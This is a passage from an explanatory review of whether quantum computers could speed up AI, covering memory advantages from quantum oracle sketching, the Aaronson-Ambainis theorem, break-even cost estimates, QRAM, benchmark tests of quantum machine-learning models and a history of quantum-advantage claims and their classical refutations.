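The formula also shows that an exponential advantage can be negligible in practice. If Q is N^0.49 and Q_C is N, the classical machine needs at least N^0.02 bits. For large enough N, that is exponentially more than a power of log N, but N^0.02 reaches 1,000 only when N is 10¹⁵⁰. Zhao and colleagues suggest that quantum computers may also have an exponential memory advantage in recommendation systems, where Tang's classical algorithm left a polynomial quantum speedup. If so, whether that advantage matters in practice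 will depend on the exponents.

These theorems depend only on quantum mechanics being correct. HHL's speedup would disappear if someone found a fast way to simulate quantum computers on classical ones, but the memory advantage would remain. So for memory, quantum oracle sketching meets the condition of beating the best possible classical method more firmly than any result in the previous section. But the classical limit comes from specially built datasets. A general-purpose classical method with too little memory must fail on those datasets, but it could still do well on the data people actually have.

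### Memory is not speed

The quantum computer still has to read about N samples, which takes time proportional to N. A classical machine with about N units of memory can store the data. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that such a machine has a comparable running time and may be faster in practice because classical operations are quicker.

Quantum machines provably need fewer samples, and therefore less time, than classical machines that are short of memory, if the data keep changing while the underlying rule stays the same, as in a stream of product reviews whose wording drifts. In that setting, a classical machine with a memory of D^0.99 needs more samples than any fixed power of D. For data that don't change, there is evidence of an advantage but no proof. The best known classical methods with very little memory are far slower, and finding a much better one would probably require overcoming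 barriers in long-standing open problems in complexity theory.

The squared term in the formula can make the number of samples very large. With a trillion entries, 100 queries and an error of 1%, the formula gives 10¹⁸ samples, ignoring constant factors. At a million samples a second, that would take about 32,000 years. Many of the operations can be done in any order, so running them in parallel might shorten this greatly. A classical computer could store the same trillion entries, at two bytes each, on a 2-terabyte disk.

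The advantage would matter most for data too large to store. Quantum Frontiers' *Unleashing the Advantage of Quantum AI*, a post by Haimeng Zhao, gives the example of the Large Hadron Collider, which produces petabytes an hour and keeps perhaps one event in a hundred thousand. AI companies, by contrast, already store their training data and can reread them at will. The post's claim most likely to make headlines is that 300 logical qubits would outperform a classical computer built from every atom in the observable universe. Zhao immediately adds that seeing this would take universe-scale datasets and processing time.

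### Film reviews and blood cells

Zhao and colleagues tested whether the advantage might extend to real data, using a standard collection of film reviews and gene-activity measurements from 68,000 blood cells. They separated positive reviews from negative ones with a linear classifier, which gives each word a weight and adds up the weights in a review. On the cell data, they tested both classification and a search for the main direction of variation.

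Zhao and colleagues did not run these tests on a quantum computer. Because the quantum algorithm provably converges to the exact solution, they computed that solution classically and counted the logical qubits the quantum version would use. For 50,000 items and 100,000 features, with at most 30,000 nonzero entries in any row or column, their formula gives 54 logical qubits plus one ordinary stored number. Doubling both the number of items and the number of features adds only two or three qubits.

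Zhao and colleagues compared the quantum algorithm's memory use with that of several classical methods, counting one qubit as one stored number. Methods that store every nonzero entry needed about a million times more memory, as did quantum algorithms that use QRAM. Streaming methods, which save memory by randomly merging words into fewer buckets, needed about ten thousand times more to reach the same accuracy. Two streaming methods that learn which words to keep gained up to seven percentage points of accuracy at medium memory sizes but didn't close the memory gap. They left methods tuned to a particular dataset for future work, so the comparison may somewhat overstate the quantum algorithm's advantage.

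In absolute terms the savings are small. A million times 60 numbers, at four bytes each, takes up 240 megabytes, and ten thousand times 60 takes up 2.4 megabytes, both less than any phone's memory. The tests support the claim that quantum memory needs grow very slowly, but memory was not a constraint on these datasets.

These results are also far from training a large language model. The review classifier ignores word order and has one weight per word, while a language model has many nonlinear layers and billions of weights, and no theorem here covers that kind of training. Getting the trained model out of the computer is also a problem, because a run yields at most one bit per qubit. A computer with 1,000 qubits would need at least 1.6 billion runs to output a model with 100 billion weights of 16 bits each, and every run would have to process its own stream of samples. Quantum oracle sketching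 avoids this problem only because its models are tiny. Zhao writes in the same post that the results "do not yet imply immediate utility" for large language models.

### What it would take to run it

Markidis (2026), in *Practical Considerations for Processing Massive Classical Data via Quantum Oracle Sketching*, accepts the theorems and asks what hardware they require. The quantum state has to last for the entire stream, including any time the computer spends waiting for the next sample. Without error correction, the state can be lost before the stream ends, even if each update is very fast. Each new sample must also control a computation already under way, whereas most quantum computers today run a finished program and then return the results.

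One way around both problems is to gather the samples first and compile them into a fixed circuit. Markidis tried this on 32 artificial DNA sequences, eight mutated copies of each of four parents, where the task was to find another copy of the same parent. In a simulation without hardware noise, a single query built from 8,192 samples found a copy of the right parent 99% of the time, although the sequences contained 16,288 short segments to sample from. A rough sketch of the data can therefore still give good answers. But the classical computer must store the circuit, so the proven memory advantage no longer applies.

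The circuits were also far too long to run without error correction. For a smaller version with eight sequences and nine qubits, 1,024 samples took about a million two-qubit gates, or roughly a thousand per sample. Merging repeated updates reduced the total to 398,000 when there was only one query. At one error per thousand gates, the reduced circuit would still have about 400 errors. Markidis let only neighbouring qubits in a line interact and used a light optimisation setting, so better compilation should shorten the circuits, but they would have to shrink a great deal.

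### Does the advantage depend on the order of the data?

A classical machine can need much more memory than a quantum computer just because of the order in which the data arrive. Suppose the bits of a long string arrive first, followed by claims about which pairs of bits match, and the machine must decide whether the claims are all true or all false. For n bits, a classical machine must store about √n of them, while a quantum computer needs only about log n qubits. If bits and claims arrive in random order, the quantum advantage disappears, because a classical program can take an early claim and wait for its two bits. Voronova (2026) points out in *Four Ways to Stream* that earlier one-pass quantum advantages for graph problems all relied on classical memory limits that depend on the order of the data in this way.

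The limits that Zhao and colleagues proved also assume data in structured blocks. *Exponential quantum space advantage in random data streams* (Bouland, Ding and Jain, November 2026) showed that an exponential advantage can survive without that structure. The problem starts from an error-correcting code, which is a list of allowed words with n symbols each, and a random table that marks each possible symbol at each position with 0 or 1. The task is to output an allowed word whose symbols are all marked 1. When the table's entries arrive in uniformly random order, the number of qubits a quantum computer needs grows as a power of n, while any classical machine needs exponentially many bits. An AI model supplied the first sketch of the classical half of the proof.

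Voronova's paper, first posted in October, examines when quantum memory and random order help, and gives examples of nearly every combination. On one problem, the two together do exponentially better than either alone, because measuring a quantum state to answer one request destroys it. If all the data come first, answering m requests takes on the order of m qubits, but if data keep arriving between requests, a small quantum memory can rebuild its state each time. On another problem, telling whether a network consists of long loops or of loops twice as long, neither helps. Every machine needs memory proportional to the size of the network, so quantum memory is not a general substitute for ordinary memory.

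Gülbahar (2026), in *Exponential Quantum Memory Advantage for Late-Graph Smoothness and Spectral Estimation*, applied sketching to a network of N sensors whose readings must be erased before anyone knows which sensors are neighbours. Estimating how often neighbours disagree then takes about log N qubits, while a classical computer needs at least about √N bits. The gap is exponential, but for a trillion sensors √N is a million bits, or 125 kilobytes, and a known classical method needs about √N·log N bits, or about 5 megabytes. If the map of neighbours is available from the start, a classical computer also needs only about log N bits. Gülbahar doesn't claim any near-term gain in hardware.

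### Older proofs based on cryptography

Before quantum oracle sketching, the best-known exponential advantages in learning from ordinary data relied on data with a cryptographic problem hidden in it. Yunchao Liu, Srinivasan Arunachalam and Kristan Temme published a well-known example in 2021 that uses powers of a number modulo a prime. Modulo 23, for instance, the powers of 5 are 1, 5, 2, 10, 4, 20, 8, 17, 16, 11, 9, 22 and so on, through every number from 1 to 22. If we label the first eleven positive and the rest negative, the labels look random in numerical order (1 and 2 are positive, 3 is negative, 4 and 5 are positive, 6 and 7 are negative), but they form two solid blocks when the numbers are arranged by exponent.

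In the real task, the prime has hundreds of digits and the positive block starts at a secret exponent. Finding a number's exponent is the discrete logarithm problem, which Shor's quantum algorithm solves quickly and some encryption depends on. Liu, Arunachalam and Temme proved that a quantum learner can predict the labels accurately, and that a classical learner that did noticeably better than guessing could be turned into a fast classical method for discrete logarithms. The speedup therefore depends on the assumption that no such method exists. It saves time, which is closer to what AI companies want than a saving in memory.

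Zhao and colleagues call the problems behind such speedups "highly contrived". The quantum learner's advantage comes entirely from a pattern that the designers planted in the data. Nobody has found such patterns, which include discrete logarithms, in ordinary data such as film reviews or web pages. Casper Gyurik and Vedran Dunjko noted in 2023 that in most such examples the hard part is evaluating the rule that generated the labels, not discovering it. Quantum oracle sketching is less contrived because its algorithm works on any sparse, well-conditioned dataset, though the proof that classical algorithms fail relies on artificial cases.

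### The Aaronson-Ambainis theorem

Quantum computers achieve their largest speedups on inputs with a special pattern. In 2009 Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis published a conjecture about polynomials which implies that, for yes-or-no questions, these speedups require some such pattern. Turturean proved the conjecture in November 2026 in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture*. The startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) says in an announcement with the same title (2026) that an AI model found the argument on the third day of a run. The proof checker Lean accepted the proof, and *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework* (2026) gives another.

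Suppose a quantum algorithm answers a yes-or-no question about a long string of bits after reading it T times, where each read can be a superposition of many positions. Turturean's theorem implies that a classical algorithm can estimate the probability of a yes to within ε, on all but a fraction δ of the possible strings, by reading at most

(4T)⁸ / (ε¹⁴ δ⁸)

bits. For a fixed ε and δ this is a polynomial in T, so on most inputs the quantum computer can't save exponentially many reads.

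The probability of a yes is a polynomial of degree at most 2T in the bits of the string. The theorem guarantees that some bit has a substantial influence on this polynomial unless it is nearly constant. The classical algorithm reads the most influential bit, fixes its value and repeats until the polynomial barely varies. PSI's announcement illustrates influence with the polynomial 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃, where each x is 0 or 1. Flipping x₄ changes the value by 0.5, far more than flipping any other bit does. If x₄ is 0, the value lies between 0.1 and 0.4, and if it is 1, between 0.6 and 0.9. After reading only x₄, the algorithm can therefore guess 0.2 in the first case or 0.7 in the second and be off by at most 0.2.

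The theorem does not rule out large polynomial advantages. With T = 10 and both ε and δ at 0.1, the upper bound on classical reads is about 7 × 10³⁴, though the true requirement may be far lower. The bound also counts only reads, not the computation needed to choose which bit to read next, which could take much longer.

Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, writes that the theorem excludes only one kind of speedup, which he and Ambainis had already conjectured did not exist. He was replying to the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who had announced on social media that "the dream of quantum supremacy is dead". The theorem doesn't affect Shor's algorithm, whose key step works on a periodic input, or simulations of physics and chemistry, which generally don't depend on reading a long input.

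### Why the theorem does not contradict the memory results

The theorem limits savings in reads, and quantum oracle sketching doesn't save any. It reads about N samples, and a classical machine that could store them would also succeed. The classical algorithm in the theorem can choose which bit to read next, while a machine with little memory has to process the samples in the order they arrive. The datasets that Zhao and colleagues use to make classical machines fail also contain a hidden Forrelation pattern, so they are not typical random inputs.

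The result by Bouland and colleagues uses random data, but it is consistent with the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture because it asks for an allowed word instead of a yes or no. Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026) note in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, an exposition of Turturean's proof, that the equivalent statement for search problems like this one is false. Takashi Yamakawa and Mark Zhandry had already found a search problem on random data that a quantum computer can solve with exponentially fewer reads than a classical one, and Bouland and colleagues use the same problem.

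| Problem | What the quantum computer saves | Input | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excluded by the Aaronson-Ambainis theorem | Exponentially many reads | Most random strings | Yes or no |
| Period finding, the key step in Shor's algorithm | Exponentially many reads | Periodic | The period |
| Classification with quantum oracle sketching | Memory | Hidden pattern in the proof; sparse, well-conditioned data for the algorithm | A label |
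| The code problem of Yamakawa and Zhandry | Exponentially many reads, and memory | Random | An allowed word |

Text and images are far from random, so the theorem doesn't exclude an exponential speedup for AI. But it implies that anyone who claims to answer yes-or-no questions with exponentially fewer reads should be able to name the pattern their algorithm exploits. Forecasters can then check whether AI training data contain that pattern.

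## Cost estimates and benchmark tests of quantum machine learning

A quantum computer that needs fewer steps than a classical one can still take longer and cost more, because its error-corrected operations are slow and because loading the data and reading out the answer take time. Meanwhile, the classical computer can often split its work among thousands of processors.

### The break-even point

Suppose a quantum algorithm takes M steps and the best classical algorithm takes Mᵏ, where k is the degree of the speedup (2 for quadratic, 4 for quartic). If a quantum step takes r times as long as a classical one, the quantum computer finishes first when Mᵏ is greater than r·M, which means

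M > r^(1/(k − 1)).

Multiplying this number of steps by the length of a quantum step gives the break-even time. For illustration, the table assumes that r is 10 billion and a quantum step takes 1 millisecond. In the last column, the classical computer spreads its work over 1,000 processors, which has the same effect as multiplying r by 1,000.

| Speedup | Quantum steps to break even | Break-even time | Break-even time against 1,000 processors |
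|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 10 billion | 116 days | 317 years |
| Cubic | 100,000 | 100 seconds | 53 minutes |
| Quartic | 2,154 | 2 seconds | 22 seconds |

With a quadratic speedup, the quantum computer breaks even only after running for 116 days, and it must run for more than three years to be ten times faster. The last column also shows when the quantum computer becomes cheaper, if an hour on it costs as much as an hour on 1,000 classical processors. With an exponential speedup, where the classical algorithm takes 2ᴹ steps, the quantum computer breaks even after only 39 steps.

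### Estimates since 2020

The formula comes from *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage* (2020), by Babbush, McClean and colleagues at Google, including Hartmut Neven. They assumed superconducting qubits and the surface code, an error-correction scheme for qubits laid out on a flat grid. The bottleneck was the Toffoli gate, which flips one bit if two others are both 1 and is the usual building block for ordinary logic on a quantum computer. Each Toffoli gate uses up a special state purified from noisier ones, and they estimated that the whole process takes 170 microseconds per gate. A classical chip does comparable logic in less than a nanosecond.

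In the most generous case Babbush and colleagues considered, each step needed only 100 Toffoli gates. A quadratic speedup then broke even after 2.4 hours against one processor core and after about a year against 3,000 cores. The quantum computer would probably need thousands of cores for error correction alone. For simulated annealing, an optimisation method that makes random changes and becomes more selective about which ones to keep, they also considered classical computers running a thousand times faster by working in parallel. A quadratic speedup would then break even after 880 years and a quartic speedup, if one existed, after 29 minutes. They concluded that quadratic speedups would not give early error-corrected machines an advantage unless error correction improved a great deal.

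Better hardware could change that conclusion. With a quadratic speedup, the break-even time is proportional to the square of the gate time, so gates ten times faster would cut it from 880 years to 8.8 years, and gates a thousand times faster would cut it to under eight hours.

Hoefler, Häner and Troyer (2023), in *Disentangling Hype from Practicality*, deliberately chose assumptions that favoured quantum computing. They compared a single chip the size of Nvidia's A100, a GPU from 2020, with a future quantum machine that had 10,000 logical qubits and could operate on all of them at once every 10 microseconds. The quantum machine could do about 10,500 low-precision multiplications a second, compared with 195 trillion for the A100. They then calculated how much arithmetic each step of an algorithm could contain if the quantum machine had to beat a special-purpose chip, with as many transistors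 as the A100, within about two weeks. The limit was 2.8 million multiplications per step with a quartic speedup but only 0.2 with a quadratic one, so a quadratic speedup didn't leave room for even one multiplication per step. They listed many current quantum approaches to training machine-learning models among the likely dead ends.

These estimates make the quartic gap that Chakrabarti and colleagues proved more interesting than a quadratic one would have been, although their proof doesn't include the resources needed to build the data structures.

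In *The Fast for the Curious*, McArdle, Dalzell and colleagues (2025) collected newer estimates for a range of problems. They assumed that a Toffoli gate takes less than a fifth as long as Babbush and colleagues assumed. By the formula, this shortens quadratic break-even times about thirtyfold, so the 880-year break-even time falls to 29 years.

| Problem | Physical qubits | Running time |
|---|---|---|
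| Breaking 256-bit elliptic-curve encryption | 1.9 million | 17 minutes |
| Energy of a molecule | 2.2 million | 8 hours per run |
| Factoring a 2,048-bit number | 3.1 million | 2 days |
| Pricing financial options | 29 million | 3.7 days per run |
| Energy of a material | 2.8 billion | 14 years per run |
| Simple fluid dynamics | 97 million | 18 billion years per run |
| Portfolio optimisation | 17 billion | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ years per run |

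The qubit counts exclude the qubits that prepare the special states, and many applications need tens or hundreds of runs. McArdle and colleagues expect the estimates to improve, substantially so for portfolio optimisation, and describe ways to shorten the runtime by using more qubits. But they think the most promising applications may still take days once all the repetitions are included. The list covers chemistry, physics, finance and cryptography, but not machine learning.

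Other estimates fit the same pattern. *Practical advantage beyond the quadratic speedup limit with fully-quantum walks* (2026) calculates a break-even time of about 1,000 years for quantum walks, the quantum counterpart of random searches, even if each physical operation takes only 20 nanoseconds. *Kardashev scale Quantum Computing for Bitcoin Mining* (2026) finds that classical machines are still faster and cheaper at Bitcoin's search problem, despite the quadratic speedup Grover's algorithm offers. By contrast, simulating how a quantum system changes over time gets exponentially harder for a classical computer as the system grows. *Quantum-classical crossover in fault-tolerant quantum dynamics simulation* (2026) estimates that quantum computers overtake classical ones at this task when the system has a few tens of particles or sites, a size within reach of early error-corrected machines.

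### Training a neural network on a quantum computer

The most direct estimate for AI concerns a proposal by Liu and colleagues to speed up all of training exponentially. Their method writes the weight changes over many training steps as one linear system, adds products of weights as extra unknowns to handle the nonlinear terms, and solves the system with a variant of the HHL algorithm. The number of quantum operations grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of weights.

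*A Realistic End-to-End Runtime Crossover Estimation for Quantum-Enhanced Training* (Wolf, Sakhnenko and colleagues, 2026) estimates how long quantum-enhanced training would take for 100 steps on an image-recognition network if the user reads out only 100 weights. Without readout, the quantum solver takes as long as a classical solver for the same linear system at about 1,000 weights, when both need about a billion seconds, or 32 years. Reading out 100 weights to within 1% takes about 10 billion runs. Including this readout moves the break-even point to about a million weights and 10¹⁹ seconds.

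But nobody trains networks by solving that linear system on a classical computer. Compared with ordinary training, the quantum method broke even at about 10²¹ weights, a billion times as many as in a trillion-weight model, and after more than 10²⁰ seconds, or trillions of years. Even on larger networks, it could be at most about 100 times faster, because a classical computer must calculate one full set of adjustments to start the quantum method, while ordinary training calculates 100. If the user wanted 10% of the weights instead of a fixed 100 weights, the quantum computer would never break even.

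The exact figures depend on assumptions that could be wrong by many orders of magnitude in either direction. Wolf and colleagues favored the quantum computer by assuming gates that take 10 nanoseconds, thousands of times faster than Babbush and colleagues had expected, and a classical computer about a million times slower than one H100. But they also assumed that the 10 billion quantum runs happen one after another, and they used an older, slower quantum solver because nobody had published a detailed hardware estimate for the better one. By a rough calculation that ignores constant factors, the better solver would be several hundred thousand times faster, but the break-even time would still be around ten million years. A practical version would need a different algorithm, with a much more efficient way to read out the weights and less classical preparation.

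### What QRAM would cost

Hoefler and colleagues estimated that a hypothetical future quantum computer could take in one gigabit of data a second, a ten-thousandth of the rate of a classical chip, so one pass through two terabytes would take it about four and a half hours, compared with 1.6 seconds for the chip. They concluded that quantum computers will be useful for large calculations on small amounts of data. *Quantum Deep Learning* (2026), a review, adds that for a matrix without structure, the work needed to build a quantum circuit that gives access to it can grow almost in proportion to the matrix's size.

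QRAM is supposed to solve this problem. *Architectures for a quantum random access memory* (2008) proposed a design in which a memory with N entries has about N gates but activates only about log N of them in each read. With a trillion entries, each read would activate about 40 gates instead of a trillion.

Jaques and Rattew (2023), in *QRAM*, doubt that anyone can get this saving in practice. An ordinary memory can send a request down a single path to a single location, but a request in superposition may involve every location, so the hardware has to be ready to respond at all of them. In most quantum computers, a gate is an action, such as a laser pulse, that a controller applies to the qubits. The controller would therefore have to act on every part of the memory during every read, which Jaques and Rattew call active QRAM.

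With active QRAM, even Grover's algorithm is slower than a simple search. It finds one item among a trillion in about a million reads, but each read takes about a trillion operations. The total is 10¹⁸ operations, a million times more than a classical computer needs to check every item. The operations within a read could run in parallel, but this would take something like a trillion controllers, each with a little computing power, and those controllers could check the whole list at once without any qubits. Jaques and Rattew used this kind of argument to prove that most of the quantum advantage in linear algebra disappears with active QRAM. They add that loading small tables this way can still be worthwhile, for example in chemistry.

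Passive QRAM would need no outside control once a read had started, as the 2008 design intended. Nothing could correct errors during the read, so the components would have to be almost free of noise. *Resilience of quantum random access memory to generic noise* (2020) notes that in naive designs the error grows in proportion to the size of the memory. *Quantum Deep Learning Still Needs a Quantum Leap* (2025) warns that errors might restrict some algorithms to problems of about a trillion (2⁴⁰) entries, although matrix inversion and many machine-learning algorithms tolerate errors better.

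Jaques and Rattew concluded in 2023 that passive QRAM with low resource requirements was unlikely with the designs that existed then. In October 2026, *Scalable Passive QRAM* presented a blueprint and showed that passive QRAM is feasible in principle. This weakens the case that QRAM will always require too many resources, but a blueprint is far from a working memory with known resource requirements. *Scalable Passive QRAM* also agrees with the critics about active loading, which it says makes big-data applications "essentially dead on arrival". Quantum oracle sketching avoids QRAM but still has to read its samples one by one.

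### Benchmark tests of trained quantum models

In another approach to quantum machine learning, researchers build a quantum circuit with adjustable settings and tune them on examples, much as they would tune the weights of a neural network. The circuit processes one example at a time, so it doesn't need QRAM or have to hold the whole dataset in superposition. Some of these models can run on existing machines, and the case for them rests mostly on tests rather than on a proof of speedup.

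The published tests looked encouraging. *Better than classical?* (Bowles, Ahmed and Schuld, 2024) examined 55 papers whose title or abstract mentioned quantum machine learning and some form of the word "outperform". About 40% claimed that a quantum model had beaten a classical one, and only three found that it had not. Bowles and colleagues worked at Xanadu, a quantum computing company, so they had no obvious motive to make quantum models look bad.

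For their own test, Bowles and colleagues started with 3,500 papers, kept influential ones that proposed a model they could test, and sampled from these at random. This left 12 quantum models, which they simulated without noise on up to 18 qubits. They compared these with standard classical models on 160 datasets. The datasets covered six kinds of two-way classification, ranging from points on either side of a flat boundary to shrunken images of handwritten digits. They tuned every model, quantum or classical, by trying all combinations of a chosen set of values, which took 540 training runs per dataset for one quantum model.

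The 12 models fell into three families, and in each family the standard classical model ranked first overall. Most quantum models did worst on the task with the flat boundary, which should have been the easiest. The best quantum neural network was a hybrid that placed a quantum circuit between classical layers.

Bowles and colleagues also removed entanglement from some of the models. Entangled qubits can't be described one at a time, and without entanglement a classical computer can easily simulate these circuits. The hybrid model did just as well without it, which suggests that its accuracy came mostly from its classical layers. Two other models became less accurate, so entanglement may have helped them, though a better design without it might have done equally well.

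A thought experiment in the same paper shows how honest researchers could have produced the earlier, more favourable results. Suppose quantum models score 0.55 on average and classical ones 0.65. If each of 100 researchers tries 20 quantum models and publishes only the best, the published quantum models average 0.74.

Most newer test results agree with those of Bowles and colleagues. *Quantum vs. Classical Machine Learning* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared seven pairs of models and found that the quantum models did not yet surpass the classical ones in overall accuracy or training time, though they showed some promise at filtering noise and avoiding false positives.

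*Matched but Not Better* (2026) tested whether quantum and classical models performed equally well, which takes stronger evidence to show than a failure to detect a difference. It used six medical datasets and gave every model the same inputs and the same 25 splits into training and test data. The score was the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A four-qubit model scored 0.006 lower than its closest classical counterpart, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.017 lower to 0.004 higher. On one dataset it scored 0.076 lower than the best classical model. The main practical burden was repeating measurements often enough to estimate each output, rather than gate noise.

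Two results favour the quantum models. *Do We Really Need Quantum Machine Learning?* (Vhaduri, Gammon and Dibbo, 2026) reports that a quantum classifier trained on 1,000 samples recognised handwritten digits with about 90% accuracy, against 85% for its classical counterpart, but used more computing resources. Both scores are well below the 98.6% that simple neural networks reach on the full-size version of the same collection, so the result doesn't show an advantage over good classical methods. *Quantum Machine Learning for Industrial Applications* (Monbroussou, 2025) reports that a simulated quantum image-recognition network with 755 adjustable settings beat a classical network with 990 settings on two of three image collections.

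### Barren plateaus

Larger circuits are harder to train. Training relies on the gradient, which shows how the error would change if each setting changed slightly. In a typical large circuit with random initial settings, almost every gradient is close to zero, so the training procedure cannot determine which way to adjust the settings. Researchers call this a barren plateau.

In the standard analysis, the variance of a gradient shrinks in proportion to 1/2ⁿ for n qubits. With 50 qubits, a typical gradient is about 3 × 10⁻⁸. A quantum computer must estimate gradients by averaging random measurements, so distinguishing one this small from zero takes about 10¹⁵ runs. At a million runs a second, doing this for one parameter in one training step would take about 36 years.

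Designers can avoid barren plateaus by restricting the circuit to a small part of the space of possible quantum states, but a classical computer can often keep track of that part too. Kerenidis (2026), in *Scalable Quantum Machine Learning*, gives the example of quantum convolutional networks, a popular design modelled on classical image-recognition networks. Researchers first proved that these networks have no exponential barren plateaus. Others later showed that a classical computer can effectively simulate them, because with random initial settings they respond only to simple, local features of the data. The networks had done well on datasets for which such features were enough. Monbroussou likewise proved that one family of circuits has no barren plateau in a regime that a classical computer can simulate in polynomial time.

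This pattern holds in the designs researchers have analysed, but it has not been proved for every circuit. Polynomial time can still be slow, so a quantum computer might keep a polynomial advantage, and Monbroussou suggests that optical machines with high repetition rates could benefit. That advantage would still have to pass the break-even test above.

Kerenidis, who co-invented the quantum recommendation algorithm that Tang later matched, proposes a design that is meant to be trainable and hard to simulate. The circuit moves k particles among n qubits from a specially prepared state. The variance of a gradient is proportional to k³/n⁵, which shrinks far more slowly than 1/2ⁿ as n grows. The number of operations in the best known classical simulation grows exponentially with k. At k = 100, answering one query classically takes about 10¹⁵ operations, or roughly one second on an H100 at full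 speed. Every 20 extra particles multiply the number of operations by about a thousand.

Training this circuit could still be slow. With k = 100 and n = 300, and ignoring constant factors, a typical gradient takes about 2.4 million runs to detect. Each training step needs 4kn = 120,000 circuits, so measuring all of them that precisely would take about three days per step at a million runs a second. Rougher estimates might be enough, and several machines could share the work. Kerenidis also stresses that a function can be hard to simulate without being useful, and that only tests on real tasks and hardware can show whether these circuits learn anything valuable.

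### What small tests can't show

A simulated test can show whether a quantum model predicts well at a size a classical computer can simulate, but not whether a larger model would do better. These benchmarks also don't test HHL or other algorithms that need a large error-corrected machine. Bowles and colleagues caution that results on small datasets are a poor guide to large ones, since large amounts of data led to surprising changes in classical deep learning. They saw no sign of the quantum models catching up as the problems grew or became harder, but they tested at most 18 qubits, which is weak evidence about a machine with thousands.

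Small datasets can also make quantum models look better than they are. To fit handwritten digits into a few qubits, researchers often shrink the images or keep only two of the ten digits. Telling 0 from 1 is so easy that a simple linear classifier gets almost 100%, and when the images are shrunk to 4 × 4 pixels, 70% of the test images also appear in the training data. A high score on such a test is not evidence of a quantum advantage. Bowles and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely remove the quantum part of a model and check whether the result still holds.

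## Laboratory claims of quantum advantage and how many have lasted

The quantum models in those benchmark tests were small enough for a classical computer to simulate. Quantum-advantage experiments instead try to show a real quantum computer performing a task, useful or not, faster than any known classical method could. Researchers have claimed this advantage at least 24 times since 2019, and classical computers have since caught up or come close in ten of those cases.

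### The first eleven claims

The main count comes from *A brief history of quantum vs classical computational advantage*, a review by Ryan LaRose of Michigan State University, last revised in May 2026. It lists 11 claims made between October 2019 and March 2024, and classes two as refuted, four as weakly refuted, two as challenged and three as unrefuted. "Refuted" means that a classical computer has simulated the experiment faster than the quantum computer ran it. "Weakly refuted" means that an improved classical method could probably do this on machines expected soon. "Challenged" means that someone has greatly reduced the classical simulation time or cast doubt on part of the experiment, without meeting either standard for refutation.

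| Date | Experiment | Task | Status | Time to first refutation, weak or full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2019 | Google, 53 qubits | Random circuits | Refuted | 24 months |
| Dec 2020 | USTC, Jiuzhang | Boson sampling | Weakly refuted | 30 months |
| Jun 2021 | USTC, 56 qubits | Random circuits | Challenged | |
| Jun 2021 | USTC, Jiuzhang 2.0 | Boson sampling | Weakly refuted | 23 months |
| Sep 2021 | USTC, 60 qubits | Random circuits | Challenged | |
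| Jun 2022 | Xanadu, Borealis | Boson sampling | Weakly refuted | 12 months |
| Apr 2023 | Google, 67 qubits | Random circuits | Unrefuted | |
| Apr 2023 | Google, 70 qubits | Random circuits | Unrefuted | |
| Apr 2023 | USTC, Jiuzhang 3.0 | Boson sampling | Weakly refuted | 6 weeks |
| Jun 2023 | IBM, 127 qubits | Simulating magnets | Refuted | 12 days |
| Mar 2024 | D-Wave, 567 qubits | Simulating magnets | Unrefuted | |

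USTC is the University of Science and Technology of China. In random circuit sampling, the quantum computer applies a random sequence of gates to its qubits and then measures them, which gives a string of zeros and ones. Interference makes some strings more likely than others, and the task is to produce strings with the right probabilities. In boson sampling, the machine sends specially prepared light through a network of beam splitters and records where the photons come out.

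The entries are not all independent. Two of the three unrefuted claims come from one Google paper, and one classical algorithm, published in June 2023, weakly refuted all four boson-sampling claims. These experiments lose many photons, and much of the remaining light behaves like ordinary light, which is easy to simulate. The algorithm simulates that part with little computation and uses most of its computing time on the rest. It generated 10 million samples in at most about an hour, whereas USTC had estimated that simulating its first experiment would take 2.5 billion years.

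Researchers have also had less time to refute newer claims. LaRose wrote the D-Wave entry before anyone had published a serious attempt to reproduce that experiment's results on a classical computer.

### Google's 10,000 years

Google announced in October 2019 that its Sycamore chip had produced a million samples in 200 seconds, and estimated that Summit, one of the best supercomputers of the time, would need 10,000 years. Such samples are usually scored with the cross-entropy benchmark, which is based on the average probability that a perfect machine would give the strings produced. A perfect machine scores 1 and random guessing scores 0. Sycamore was very noisy, and its samples scored about 0.002, roughly what they would score if one in 500 came from a perfect machine and the rest were random.

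| Date | Classical time for the same task | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Oct 2019 | 10,000 years | Google's estimate |
| Oct 2019 | Days | Rival estimate that nobody has tested |
| Feb 2020 | 195 days | Estimate with a better algorithm |
| Mar 2021 | 5 days on 60 GPUs | Real run, but the samples were correlated |
| Nov 2021 | 15 hours on 512 GPUs | Real run |
| Jun 2024 | 86 seconds on 1,432 GPUs | Real run, with three million samples |

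Most of these simulations used tensor networks, which turn each gate into a small table of numbers and then combine the tables until only the answer is left. The order matters a lot, because a bad one produces huge intermediate tables. Google's figure of 10,000 years applied to one particular algorithm, and other researchers soon found better ones.

The classical simulations also took advantage of the noise in Google's samples. Those samples scored only 0.002 for fidelity, which measures how closely a quantum state matches the intended one, so a classical program didn't have to do any better. The November 2021 simulation cut eight connections in the network. Each cut halved the fidelity, leaving 1/2⁸, or about 0.004, which was still twice Google's score. The 2024 simulation divided the problem into pieces and computed only 0.03% of them.

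Google's claim lasted two years before a weak refutation and four years and eight months before a full one. The classical simulation in the full refutation still used about three times as much electricity as LaRose attributes to cooling the quantum chip (13.7 kilowatt-hours versus 4.3).

### IBM's 127 qubits

IBM's experiment of June 2023 simulated a grid of tiny magnets regularly kicked by a magnetic field. IBM presented it as evidence of the "utility" of quantum computers because it produced average values of the kind physicists study, whereas random circuit sampling produces meaningless strings. The longest circuits had 2,880 two-qubit gates. IBM also tried two kinds of classical tensor network simulation on the problem, and both failed.

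Twelve days later, another group posted a simulation that ran on a laptop in a few minutes. By September, others had cut the time to a few seconds. Kshetrimayum, Jahromi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Quantum Advantage* why IBM's comparison had failed. One of the networks IBM used arranged the qubits in a line, which could place neighbours on the chip far apart. The successful simulation copied the chip's layout. The chip has no short loops, so the connections around any one qubit branch like a tree, and a fast approximation called belief propagation works very well on trees.

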